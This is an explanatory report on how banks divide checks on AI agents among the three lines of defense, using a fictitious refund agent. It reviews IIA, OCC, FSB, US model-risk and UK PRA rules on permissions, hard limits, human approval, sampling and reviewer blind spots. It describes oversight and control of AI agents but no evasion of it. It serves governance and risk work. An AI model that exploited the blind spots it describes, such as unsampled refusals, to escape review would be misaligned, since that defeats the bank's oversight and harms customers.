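# How banks divide checks on AI agents among the three lines of defense

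## The three lines of defense and the checks on an AI agent's actions

Banks divide risk control among three groups of staff, called the three lines of defense. The first line is the business, operations and technology units that run an activity and own its risks. The second line is the risk management and compliance functions, which set limits, challenge the first line and test its controls. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board's audit committee independent assurance about the other two. Banks designed this division for human employees and ordinary software, but some now also use AI agents, which can issue a refund or change a customer's record without waiting for a person. Some checks on an agent run before it acts, and others examine a portion of its work afterwards. The bank has to decide which line performs each check.

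### What an agent does that a scoring model does not

A credit-scoring model takes in facts about an applicant and returns a number, and a loan officer or a fixed piece of software then decides what happens next. Often no person is involved. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a consultation draft titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It lists banks whose models approve or decline card applications and requests for a higher credit line. Automation alone therefore does not separate an agent from a scoring model. Programmers settle in advance what each score leads to, whereas an agent receives a goal, plans its own steps toward it and carries them out by calling other systems, such as the customer database, the card system or the ledger.

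An agent's wrong action changes an account balance immediately, whereas a wrong score does no harm until a person or another system uses it. The FSB notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and can go wrong at any of them, and that the resulting actions may be difficult or impossible for people to undo. Agents are also a less stable target for testing. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes a passage from the final guidance, published on 15 October, saying that an agent's actions and capabilities can shift over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

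It is hard to say exactly how many banks use agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 52% said they were adopting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% further along. The 52% covers all the firms surveyed, though it is easy to misread as a figure for banks in TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), a Reuters story that puts it next to the FSB's draft. More than half of the firms were fintechs, of which 57% were adopting agents. Among the 149 traditional institutions, which include insurers and asset managers as well as banks, the share was 45%. That is the closer figure for banks, but it could be too high or too low. Firms volunteered for the survey and rated their own progress, which probably pushes the number up.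 But only 19 of the 352 had more than 50,000 employees, and the FSB counts large international banks among the more advanced users of AI, so the survey could also understate adoption by banks.

### An example: the refund agent

From here on, the example is a fictitious bank whose agent handles two kinds of request. In a card dispute, a customer says a card charge is wrong and asks for the money back. In a fee refund, a customer asks the bank to return a fee, such as a late fee. The agent reads the request, looks up the charge and the account history, and decides. If it approves the request, it credits the account. Either way, it records the outcome and writes to the customer. It takes 100,000 actions a month, where an action is one decision carried out, whether a payment or a refusal. It acts alone on requests of up to $500. For larger requests, an employee must approve the decision before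 it takes effect.

The $500 limit caps the damage from each action but not the total. Suppose the agent takes 100,000 actions a month and a fault makes it pay a wrong $40 credit in one of every hundred. It would pay 1,000 wrong credits a month, totaling $40,000, with each payment well below the limit.

### The three lines and what each may not do

The standard account of the lines is the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The IIA (2020) announced it on 20 July of that year as an update of the older Three Lines of Defense, reasoning that managing risk is about seizing opportunities as well as defending against losses. Banks and their supervisors have largely kept the older name. The Basel Committee's guidelines for banks, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), still call for the "three lines of defence model" in managing operational risk.

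According to the IIA, the first line delivers products and services to clients and manages the risks of doing so. It includes the back office, so at the example bank it covers both the disputes team and the engineers who connected the agent to the ledger. The IIA states that the managers who run an activity remain responsible for its risks, even where the law requires a separate risk function reporting to the board. If compliance approved the agent's design and the agent then pays the wrong people, the disputes team is still responsible for the error. Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, likewise argues that a business team cannot pass accountability to a vendor or a data science team. She co-founded a company that sells software in this field, so her article is better read as an illustration than as evidence.

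The second line supplies expertise, monitoring and challenge. The IIA allows one team, or even one person, to hold both first-line and second-line roles, so the Three Lines Model does not forbid a compliance officer from approving refunds and later testing those approvals. But she would then be checking her own work, and the bank would learn little from her test that it could not have learned from the disputes team. To be useful as a second line, she has to stay out of the decisions she tests. The FSB's draft was stricter on this point than the IIA and called for risk management and testing to remain functionally separate from the teams that develop the AI. The second line also may not present its findings as those of an outsider. The IIA describes it as "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines, because its advice and challenge are part of how management reaches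 decisions.

Internal audit has the strictest limits. It answers to the board, which hires and fires its head. It may not make decisions or take actions that belong to management, and it may not give assurance on an activity it runs or has recently run. If the head of audit took charge of the refund agent for six months, the board would have to find a qualified third party to audit the agent for that period.

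### Checks before the action and checks after it

A pre-execution check is a control that an agent's action must pass before it takes effect. The check may be automatic or performed by a person. Four kinds matter for the refund agent.

- **Permissions** determine which systems the agent can reach at all. The refund agent can read card records and post credits, but its login does not let it change a customer's address or send money to another bank.
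- **Hard limits** stop particular actions by size or number. The $500 limit is one, and a ceiling on total credits per customer per month would be another. Such a limit has to sit in software outside the agent. An instruction to the agent to stay under $500 is only a request, and the agent may misread it.
- **Screening** compares each proposed action with the bank's records. Does the disputed charge exist? Has the bank already refunded it? Does the amount match?
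- **Human approval** puts a person between the decision and its effect.

The FSB's draft listed similar measures for agents that handle money, including approval by two people for payments above a set value and a rule that only a person may release the payment. In its final guidance, the FSB asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

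Once built, the automatic checks add perhaps a second to each action and need staff only for upkeep and for the cases they stop. But they stop only what somebody thought to write a rule about. People can notice problems that no rule covers, but they are slow and expensive. If an employee spent three minutes on each of the refund agent's 100,000 monthly actions, the work would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 36 full-time employees at 140 hours each. Customers would also wait for decisions that the agent could have made at once. Approvers may also stop looking at what they approve. The FSB advises firms to investigate where staff approve every recommendation from an agent without changes, since this may be rubber-stamping.

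One bank in the FSB's draft processes millions of payments a day but avoids much of that burden by having its staff approve only the rules for detecting fraud. Its agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules, and the fraud analytics team reviews each one before it goes live. This approach wouldn't work for the refund agent, because each of its decisions concerns a different customer.

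Post-execution sampling means reviewing a selection of completed actions to find errors and estimate how common they are. The first line's review of its own completed work is usually called quality control. Compliance testing is the second line's independent test of whether actions and controls met the rules. Internal audit also draws samples, mainly to check whether the controls that the other two lines describe actually operated. A team's name does not reliably indicate which line it belongs to. The IIA lists quality assurance among the second line's subjects, but many firms have a quality assurance team inside the business.

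Sampling does not make customers wait longer, and the staff time it takes depends on the size of the sample. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each of 1,000 actions a month needs 250 hours, less than the time of two employees, and spends five times as long on each case as the three-minute approver. But because the review happens after the agent has acted, it cannot prevent errors in the sampled cases. It can lead to their correction and reveal a fault in time to protect later customers. More frequent sampling can protect more of them. If the disputes team draws its sample at the end of each month, a fault may affect 100,000 actions before anyone reviews a case.

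Four more terms describe how well a review works. The *sampling frame* is the list of actions from which reviewers draw their sample, so an action missing from the list is never reviewed. *Reviewer sensitivity* is the probability that a reviewer who sees an erroneous action recognizes the error. A *blind spot* is a type of error that the review cannot find, either because the frame omits it or because sensitivity to it is near zero. For example, if the disputes team samples from the ledger's list of posted credits, wrongful refusals are a blind spot however careful the reviewers are, because refusals post no credit. *Reperformance* means repeating a check from source records, without seeing the first result, to test whether the results match. An auditor who reperforms a dispute decision decides the claim again from the card records before looking at what the agent did.

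Checking beforehand is most useful when the bank cannot undo the action. If the agent wrongly returns a $35 fee to a customer with an active account, the bank can usually correct the entry a week later. If it credits $450 to a fraudster who withdraws the money within the hour, the bank may find the error in a review the next morning but recover nothing. A size limit does not separate these cases well, since both amounts are under $500 and the agent handles both alone. Checking whether the money could leave the account quickly might help more than lowering the limit. The bank can reverse a wrong refusal at any time by paying, but only if it learns of the mistake, and a customer who has lost $35 may not bother to complain.

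### When a check happens and who makes it

The IIA states in a footnote that the lines' numbers imply no order of operations and that all the roles operate at the same time. People still tend to read the numbers as a sequence in which the business checks first, compliance next and audit last. The choice of when a check happens is separate from the choice of who makes it.

Suppose the refund agent proposes to credit a disputed charge of $900, and a person must approve the credit before the bank posts it. That person could be a disputes team supervisor, in the first line, or a fraud-risk officer, in the second. The supervisor knows the work well but is also responsible for the backlog, which is a reason to approve quickly. The officer has no backlog to clear, but once she has approved the credit, she can no longer test that approval independently. After the bank posts the credit, any of the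 three lines could check it, through the disputes team's quality control, a compliance test or an audit sample. An internal auditor may not approve the credit, because that is a management decision, but she may examine before launch whether the approval step works.

The person who designs a check need not be the one who carries it out. In Serine's division of the work, the business names the exact point at which the agent must stop and a person must decide. Compliance and risk functions decide which types of decision need sampling and what evidence the business must keep, and auditors trace real cases from input to action. At the example bank, the second line could write the sampling rules, the disputes team could draw and review a sample every month, and internal audit could later reperform some of those reviews.

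## What US bank supervisors require of each line

The most detailed US rules on the three lines come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the Treasury Department that supervises national banks. These guidelines for large banks, known as the heightened standards, are in Appendix D to Part 30 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The OCC (2025) traces them to the 2008 financial crisis, which showed how much damage large, interconnected financial companies could do. In 2010 it began telling large banks informally what it expected of their governance, and in 2014 it put those expectations in writing.

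Appendix D applies to banks with average total assets of at least $50 billion, to smaller banks whose parent company controls such a bank, and to any other bank whose operations the OCC finds highly complex or unusually risky. If the fictitious bank with the refund agent is a national bank with $200 billion in assets, the OCC expects it to fit the agent into the three lines as Appendix D defines them. Congress lets the OCC issue such standards as regulations or guidelines. The OCC chose guidelines, so Appendix D describes what a bank "should" do, and that choice now affects what an examiner can do about a bank that falls short.

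### Which teams belong to the first line

The OCC's term for the first line is front line units. A unit, or a function within it, qualifies if it is accountable for at least one of the risks that Appendix D covers and also does at least one of three things:

- It works to generate revenue or reduce expenses.
- It provides operational support or servicing for the delivery of products or services to customers.
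- It provides technology services to any unit or function that Appendix D covers.

The 2023 edition of the code lists eight covered risks. The two that matter most for the refund agent are operational risk, which includes losses from faulty systems and mistaken payments, and compliance risk, the risk of breaking laws or rules.

The disputes team meets the test because it services customers' accounts, and the engineers who connected the agent to the ledger meet it because they provide technology services. If the bank introduced the agent to save on staff, the project also reduces expenses. Working outside the disputes team therefore doesn't make the engineers independent reviewers of the agent.

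A literal reading of the accountability condition could leave the engineers outside all three lines. Suppose the bank's policies make the disputes team alone accountable for refund errors and treat the engineers as builders who carry out orders. The engineers would then fall outside the first line, and they would not belong to the second or third because they are neither risk managers nor auditors. The bank can close this gap by stating in writing which risks the engineers are accountable for, such as an untested update or a login that gives the agent too much access.

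A unit's line depends more on what it does than on its name. A bank might set up an "AI center" beside the risk department to write the agent's instructions and manage its permissions. That work is a technology service, so the center belongs to the first line if it is accountable for a covered risk. The same reasoning can apply to part of a job. The fraud-risk officer who approves credits above $500 is in the second line, but her daily approvals support a service to customers and so seem to be a front line function. The OCC names only legal services as work it ordinarily excludes from the front line definition.

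An engineering group that provides technology services to the second or third line, such as building the software compliance uses for its tests, is also a front line unit if it is accountable for a covered risk. A bank may well ask the same engineers to build both the refund agent and the tool that tests it. Appendix D does not prohibit this, even though the engineers could then build the same mistaken assumption about how disputes work into both.

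### What makes risk management and audit independent

The OCC calls the second line independent risk management. It consists of any unit responsible for identifying, measuring, monitoring or controlling the bank's aggregate risks. The OCC defines the independence of both this line and internal audit through the reporting structure.

| Condition | Independent risk management | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
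| Rank of its head | One level below the chief executive | One level below the chief executive |
| Access | Unrestricted access to the board and its committees | Unrestricted access to the board's audit committee |
| Appointment, removal and pay of its head | The board or its risk committee approves | The audit committee approves |
| Governing documents | The board or its risk committee approves the risk governance framework | The audit committee approves the charter and audit plans |
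| Oversight | No front line executive oversees the unit | The audit committee or the chief executive oversees administration, and no front line executive oversees the unit |

Under these conditions, a manager cannot silence a critic in the usual ways. The head of consumer banking, who runs the disputes team, cannot dismiss the chief risk executive, cut her bonus or keep her findings from the board. A compliance team that reports to the head of consumer banking fails the last condition. Its tests may be careful and useful, but the bank cannot present them as work by independent risk management.

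### The duties of each line

Front line units are accountable to the chief executive and the board for all the risks of their activities. They assess material risks on an ongoing basis, write policies that include risk limits, and set up procedures for following those policies. They also follow the policies that risk management sets and keep enough qualified staff to do all this. For the refund agent, ongoing assessment would mean assessing the risks at launch and again whenever the agent gains a new tool or new instructions.

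A front line unit may do this work alone or with another unit that exists to assist it. A large bank could therefore have one control team review the work of agents in disputes, lending and payments. That team would still be part of the first line, however distant it is from each agent.

Independent risk management designs the bank's written framework for governing risk, which the board or its risk committee approves. It sets policies for the whole bank and assesses risks independently of the front line. The OCC also expects it to tell the chief executive and the board when its assessment of a material risk differs from a front line unit's, and to tell the board when it differs from the chief executive's. Suppose the disputes team puts the refund agent's error rate at 1% and risk management believes it is 4%. The board should hear about that difference if it is significant, but risk management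 can discover it only by estimating the error rate itself.

Front line units, which make up the first line, check whether they are within their limits and report to risk management at least quarterly. Risk management also monitors these limits itself when the level and type of risk make that necessary. The OCC lets the bank decide when it is, and an agent that can move money without a person's approval seems a good candidate for this extra monitoring.

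Internal audit is responsible for keeping a complete and current inventory of the bank's material processes, products, services and functions, and for assessing the risks in each. It uses this inventory to draw up an audit plan that sets how often to audit each activity. Under the plan, auditors should evaluate whether the other two lines' policies and procedures are adequate and whether staff follow them. If card disputes are a material process, the inventory should include them, and it would be out of date if it still described employees making decisions that the agent now makes.

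Auditors report their conclusions and any material issues to the audit committee in writing. For each material issue, they identify the root cause and determine whether it affects one unit or several. This matters more when a bank uses agents, since one underlying model may serve many departments. If the refund agent misreads dates on card statements because of a fault in that model, an agent in the lending department may make the same mistake on loan documents. Auditors also determine how well and how quickly the first two lines identify and resolve issues.

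At least once a year, the bank needs an independent assessment of whether the whole framework is well designed and still works. Internal audit may do this assessment itself, hire an outside party or work with one. Auditors also tell the audit committee about significant cases in which either of the other lines does not follow the framework, and they run a quality assurance program for their own work.

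Under the OCC's Appendix D, a bank setting front line pay should consider how serious the issues found by risk management and audit were and how promptly the unit fixed them. For example, a disputes manager's bonus should reflect unresolved findings as well as the size of the backlog. If it depended only on the backlog, the manager would have little reason to welcome a compliance test.

### What this means for sampling an agent's work

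Appendix D assigns responsibility for risks but contains no rules about individual transactions. It does not specify who should approve a $900 credit, which line should sample completed refunds, or how large the sample should be. A bank can still draw some conclusions from the duties the appendix assigns.

Quality control belongs in the first line because the disputes team can hardly manage the agent's risks without checking the agent's work. If compliance reviewed the completed refunds instead, it would be doing part of the work it is supposed to assess.

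The second line may use the disputes team's figures, and the quarterly reports on limits show that the OCC expects information to flow that way. But an assessment would be hard to call independent if all the evidence came from the team under assessment, so risk management or compliance should probably do some testing of its own. It could, for example, draw a separate sample or reperform some of the cases that the disputes team has already reviewed. This is an inference from the word "independent", and a bank could argue for less testing where the risk is low.

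Auditors need evidence about errors that the other lines missed. They might check that the disputes team drew its sample every month and that a supervisor signed each review form, but this would show only that the reviews took place. To find out whether the reviews caught errors, the auditors would have to redo some of them, including some that found the agent's decision correct.

The larger gap is that the independence conditions cover people and reporting lines but not evidence. If the disputes team, compliance and internal audit all drew their samples from the ledger's list of posted credits, none of them would see a wrongful refusal. The bank would still meet every independence condition, because the chief risk executive would have access to the board, the audit committee would set the head of audit's pay, and no front line executive would oversee either of their units.

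### The proposal to narrow Appendix D

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for Appendix D from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion. The number of covered institutions would fall from 38 to eight, or from 31 to five if institutions in the same banking group are counted once. The OCC first considered a threshold of $500 billion but chose $700 billion to match a recent rule on capital for the largest banks.

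The example bank, with $200 billion in assets, would no longer be covered. It could then define its own lines and, for instance, let one team both help run the refund agent and test it. The OCC writes that it would still expect such a bank to maintain a robust framework suited to its size and risks, and that the general safety standards in Appendix A of the same regulation would still apply. The OCC would also keep its power to apply Appendix D to a smaller bank with highly complex operations, but it says only extraordinary circumstances would meet the threshold for doing so.

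For the banks that remain covered, the proposal left the duties of the three lines as they were but asked for comment on changing them. Six of the questions bear directly on who should check an agent:

- Question 14 asks how to clarify the lines' roles, and whether banks should have more freedom to decide which unit performs which role.
- Question 15 asks whether to remove or adjust any of those roles.
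- Question 16 asks whether the definitions of the three lines are still appropriate.
- Questions 17 and 18 ask whether to exclude legal services outright from the first line, and whether to exclude any other units.
- Question 19 asks how each line uses new technology to carry out its duties, and whether to revise Appendix D to take account of it.

An exclusion for technology teams under question 18 could remove the engineers who build agents from the first line. Question 19 concerns technology that the lines use in their own work, such as software that compliance staff use to look for unusual transactions. It does not cover which line should check an agent that serves customers. The OCC went further in question 5 and asked whether it should rescind Appendix D altogether or reissue it as supervisory guidance.

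The comment period closed on 2 March 2026. As of 5 September, the OCC's list of final issuances for the year showed no final rule on Appendix D, so the $50 billion threshold still stood. In April, the OCC rescinded the neighboring guidelines on recovery planning, which covered how large banks should prepare for severe stress, so full repeal of Appendix D is plausible.

### Model risk guidance that excludes agents

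On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The new text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The OCC issued it to national banks with a companion bulletin, 2026-13. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

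The guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organization for others to act on their findings. The agencies warn about conflicts of interest, for example when the groups that develop and validate models have different incentives. They also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on how the risk management function is organized. Internal audit generally evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective, without repeating the validation.

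This idea of independence differs from the one in Appendix D, where the main concern is who oversees whom. It has an advantage for complicated systems, because an engineer from another team might immediately notice that an agent has stopped checking account histories, while a compliance officer with a perfect reporting line might not. In this report's terms, the engineer has higher reviewer sensitivity. But a bank could use the same flexibility to let a close colleague of the developers do the review. The UK also faces the question of how far a supervisor should insist on structure, and its Prudential Regulation Authority has its own rules on validation.

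None of this applies directly to the refund agent. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. That definition leaves out software that follows fixed rules, so the guidance doesn't cover the $500 limit or the check for duplicate refunds either. If the agent acts on fraud scores from a conventional statistical model, the guidance does cover that model, including how to validate it.

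In the same footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies write that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system outside the guidance. A bank therefore still needs controls on an excluded agent, but it has to decide for itself what they are. Although the guidance does not require it to, the bank could apply the principle of effective challenge by having experts who did not build the agent test it before launch and after each significant change.

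Even for the models the guidance covers, the agencies state that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the companion bulletin, says the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI, including agentic AI. Such a request gathers views and evidence and would not itself set any standard for agents.

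### When weak independence leads to formal criticism

Bank examiners usually write up a serious problem as a matter requiring attention, or MRA. An MRA goes to the bank's board, and the bank must correct the problem. For worse cases, the law allows enforcement orders and fines against a bank that engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice". On 27 August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a final rule that defines this phrase and limits when examiners may issue an MRA. It takes effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but it has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

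| Finding | What the examiner must show | Consequence for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | The bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and this has materially harmed its finances or, if continued, is likely to do so or to create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | Possible enforcement order or fine |
| MRA | The same kind of departure, which has caused material harm or could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or risk under current or foreseeable conditions; or an actual violation of a banking law or regulation | The board must hear of it and the bank must correct it |
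| Supervisory observation | A weakness that does not reach the level of an MRA | No duty to act or to inform the board |

Suppose an examiner finds that only the disputes team reviews the refund agent's work and that compliance has never tested it. She may be able to show that this departs from prudent practice, but to issue an MRA she must also show a reasonable expectation of material financial harm. The fault described earlier, which pays out $40,000 a month in wrong credits, would cost $480,000 a year, or about 0.0002% of assets at a bank with $200 billion in assets. Even if the fault cost a hundred times as much, or $48 million a year, the examiner would have to judge whether that was material, because the agencies declined to set a figure.

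The agencies apply a lower materiality threshold to larger and riskier banks, and may consider harm to a single business line at these banks. But they write that they would not consider narrow products that are immaterial to the bank as a whole. Fee refunds probably fit that description.

The other basis for an MRA is a violation of law, which does not require material financial harm. The agencies intend to use it only for substantive violations, including those that form a pattern, have more than a minimal effect on customers, or call for more than minimal repayments. If an agent repeated the same unlawful refusal a thousand times, the violations would seem to qualify easily. The agencies cite the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects customers when there are errors on debit cards, as an example of a banking law.

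At a bank of this size, however, that basis is mostly unavailable for refunds. The OCC and the FDIC will not issue MRAs for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion in assets, because they read the statute as giving them no authority to do so. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises those banks under those laws. But if an agent that sends payments sent money to a person under US sanctions, the OCC could issue an MRA, since the agencies count sanctions rules as banking law.

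Failing to follow Appendix D very likely would not count as a violation of law either. The agencies state that failing to follow guidelines is not a violation, and they give the general safety standards in Appendix A as an example. They do not mention Appendix D there, but it also consists of guidelines that the OCC issued under the same statute.

Examiners can still respond to weak independence by making a supervisory observation, although they may not turn it into an MRA merely because the bank ignores it year after year. They may also use the facts behind an observation to support the bank's rating. US supervisors rate banks on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). The law firm Jones Day notes in Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* that the rule's definition of financial harm covers all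 of these except management. Weak checks on an agent are a management problem, so they can still lower the management rating but do not by themselves count as financial harm. That may change, because the council that coordinates US bank examinations proposed in May 2026 to tie the ratings more closely to a bank's financial condition.

The new definition does not remove the OCC's separate power to enforce its safety standards under the statute that authorized Appendix D. The OCC seems unlikely to use that power against a bank for weak independence alone. In its 2025 proposal, it wrote that examiners and banks should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

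### The dispute over the changes

The main argument for these changes is that they would reduce the burden on banks. The OCC describes Appendix D as extremely prescriptive, citing its rules on when risk management must report to the board and what auditors must put in their reports. It argues that bank employees and directors spend time meeting these standards that they could spend on the bank's actual risks. Without the standards, a bank could also try new methods, such as software that detects suspicious transactions. The OCC expects the August rule to save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year by reducing the number of MRAs. Some of that money now goes to consultants, who may charge $150 to $1,200 an hour to help a bank respond to examiners.

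Supporters also think that examiners have focused on the wrong things. The OCC quotes Jeremy Newell's statement to a 2023 congressional hearing on that year's bank failures, in which he said that supervision had come to focus on processes instead of the financial risks those processes are supposed to control. The agencies draw a similar lesson from the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which lost depositors' confidence after its financial position weakened. They say examiners could have used the new standard to issue an MRA over the bank's exposure to rising interest rates throughout 2022. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, sees the rule as a way to reduce examiner overreach and make supervision more consistent, but doubts that much will change unless examiners' habits change too.

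Commenters who opposed the rule said it would stop examiners from acting early, because by the time material harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. Some regarded weak policies and procedures as early signs of financial trouble. Others feared that banks would spend less on controls to improve their short-term results. Commenters also worried that conduct that would threaten a small bank might never have a material effect on a very large one. The agencies acknowledge that a narrower standard for MRAs could delay the discovery of problems and lead to higher losses or, in extreme cases, to a bank's failure. They consider this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the largest financial risks.

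Much of the disagreement is about whether weak controls predict financial losses. The agencies reply that commenters asserted this link without demonstrating it, and that it does not match the agencies' own supervisory experience. But they give no data on that experience, so the question remains open. The enforcement cases against Wells Fargo and JPMorgan offer some evidence.

For an agent like the one in the example, the burden argument looks weaker than it does for Appendix D as a whole. Even if compliance reviewed a full second sample of 1,000 actions a month, the work would take less than two employees' time. The sample might find errors that cost customers hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is too little to endanger the bank and so, in most cases, too little to justify an MRA. *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the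 rule makes banks more responsible for managing such risks themselves. If a bank lets its disputes team check the team's own agent, the examiner may now make only an informal remark until the losses are large.

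## What the UK's PRA expects on independence

UK banks had adopted the three lines of defense before the 2008 financial crisis, and the model did not prevent it. In 2012 Parliament set up the joint Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards to examine standards and culture in British banking. The Commission's *Changing banking for good* (2013) concluded that the three lines appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Many banks had adopted the system with regulators' active encouragement, according to the passage reprinted in Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* (2019). The Commission found that the lines had blurred responsibility and diluted accountability, and that risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who earned the money.

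This could happen with the refund agent. The disputes team might review its sample quickly because compliance will test the same work later, and compliance might test lightly because the disputes team has already looked. If the auditors then confirm only that both reviews took place, nobody has decided whether the refunds were right.

However, the Commission's evidence came from banks that had three lines and failed, so it does not show that banks without them would have done better. Reputability (2013), a consultancy, noted that the UK's former regulator had implicitly endorsed the three-lines model in 2003. The UK kept the three lines after the Commission's report but made named people answerable for them.

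### Named senior managers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers. Its reply to the Commission (FCA, 2013) summarized the complaint that senior bankers had claimed ignorance when things went wrong or had hidden behind collective decisions, and that regulators had little realistic prospect of acting against them. The Bank of England repeated the Commission's phrase that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". It accepted that large organizations have to delegate tasks, but wrote that this must not dilute the responsibility of the most senior people.

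The result was the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a listed top job, called a senior management function (SMF). The list covers all three lines. The chief operations function is responsible for operations and technology in the first line, the chief risk and compliance oversight functions lead the second, and the head of internal audit leads the third. A written statement sets out each person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in someone's area, the regulator can penalize that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA confirmed in November 2026 that senior managers need to take reasonable steps over AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*.

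The regime gives each line a reason not to rely on the others to catch the refund agent's errors. If the agent pays the wrong customers for months, the executive over the disputes team cannot defend themselves by saying compliance should have noticed, and the head of audit has to explain why the audit plan left the agent out. But the regime mainly determines who answers for a failure, and a reviewer who cannot recognize a certain kind of error will still miss it.

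### The Rulebook's three independent functions

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks for safety and soundness, publishes its binding rules in the PRA Rulebook. Its rules on control functions come largely from European Union law that the UK kept after leaving.

A bank must have a risk management function that is independent of its operational functions and has enough authority, resources and access to the board. The head of risk must be an independent senior manager, and the bank may not remove her without the board's approval. The compliance function must be permanent and operate independently, and its staff may not take part in the services they monitor. Internal audit must be separate from the bank's other functions and activities. The rules allow some flexibility where full separation would be disproportionate for a small or simple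 firm.

These rules apply to what the PRA calls CRR firms, which are UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. They apply however a bank calculates its capital and whether or not it uses models. A mid-sized UK bank with a refund agent therefore needs the same three functions as a global bank, though it can run them on a smaller scale.

The compliance rule affects individual checks most directly. If a compliance officer approves credits above $500 before the agent posts them, she is taking part in the service, so she may not also monitor those approvals for the compliance function. The IIA's Three Lines Model would allow one person to do both. The compliance rule applies to the activity whether an employee or software carries it out, so the bank cannot avoid it by automating the disputes team. The rule does not specify how many refunds compliance should test or where the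 sample should come from.

### Which firms and models SS1/23 covers

The PRA's most detailed expectations on independent checking concern models and appear in *SS1/23* (2023), a supervisory statement, which explains what the PRA expects of firms without making a binding rule. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and formally covers only UK-incorporated firms approved to calculate how much capital they need with their own models rather than the regulator's standard formulas. The PRA narrowed the scope to this group after consultation, as its *PS6/23* (2023) records. According to a summary on JD Supra, the PRA considers that other firms, including foreign banks with a UK branch, may find the principles "useful".

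SS1/23 covers firms that have approval to use a capital model, such as a model of mortgage losses. The PRA expects these firms to apply the principles in SS1/23 to all models that inform their business decisions, including models they buy from vendors.

The latest change to SS1/23 took effect on 23 April 2026. The PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), a notice of minor amendments, clarified that the expectations are not conditions for getting a capital model approved, and that newly approved firms have 12 months to comply. The marked-up text in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) shows edits to only one paragraph of SS1/23, so its five principles are unchanged.

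The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) defines a model, in its first principle, as any quantitative method, system or approach that turns input data into output using statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques. Both the input and the output may be qualitative. The refund agent probably relies on a large language model, a statistical model trained to process and produce text. Such a model turns a customer's complaint into a decision, so it seems to fit this definition easily.

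The word "system" also affects what a bank counts as the model. It could count only the language model, or the whole agent, including its instructions, the records it looks up and the software through which it posts credits. Under the narrow reading, validators might establish that the language model understands complaints without testing whether the agent credits the right account. SS1/23 does not settle the question for agents, but the broad reading better matches the PRA's expectation that validators examine a model's inputs, calculations and supporting system.

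The PRA treats fixed rules more lightly. The $500 limit is a deterministic method, which always gives the same result for the same input. For quantitative methods like this, the PRA expects "sound and clearly documented management controls". If a set of rules is complex and has a material bearing on business decisions, the firm should also consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to it. A single payment limit is hardly complex, but a large rule set that screens every proposed refund for fraud might be.

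### Owners, developers and users

The PRA expects a bank to document who owns, develops and uses each model. The owner is accountable for ensuring that the model's performance is monitored, that the model is validated and that its entry in the bank's model inventory is accurate. Developers are accountable for researching, developing and testing the model to the bank's standards. Users are accountable for keeping to the model's intended purpose and considering its known limitations when they use its output.

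At the example bank, the head of the disputes team would probably own the agent, and the engineers who built it would be its developers. It is less clear who the user is. A loan officer can disregard a credit score for an applicant whose circumstances the model handles badly. When the refund agent acts alone, nobody considers its limitations before the customer receives the credit. The bank would have to reflect those limitations in the agent's permissions and limits, and name someone accountable for doing so.

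The PRA also expects one senior manager to have overall responsibility for the firm's framework for managing model risk. This should be the most senior person responsible for the risks from its models, and their statement of responsibilities should include the role. The PRA states that the appointment does not relieve model owners, developers and users of their own duties, so a chief risk officer who takes on the role does not become the owner of the refund agent.

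### Who validates, who monitors and who reviews

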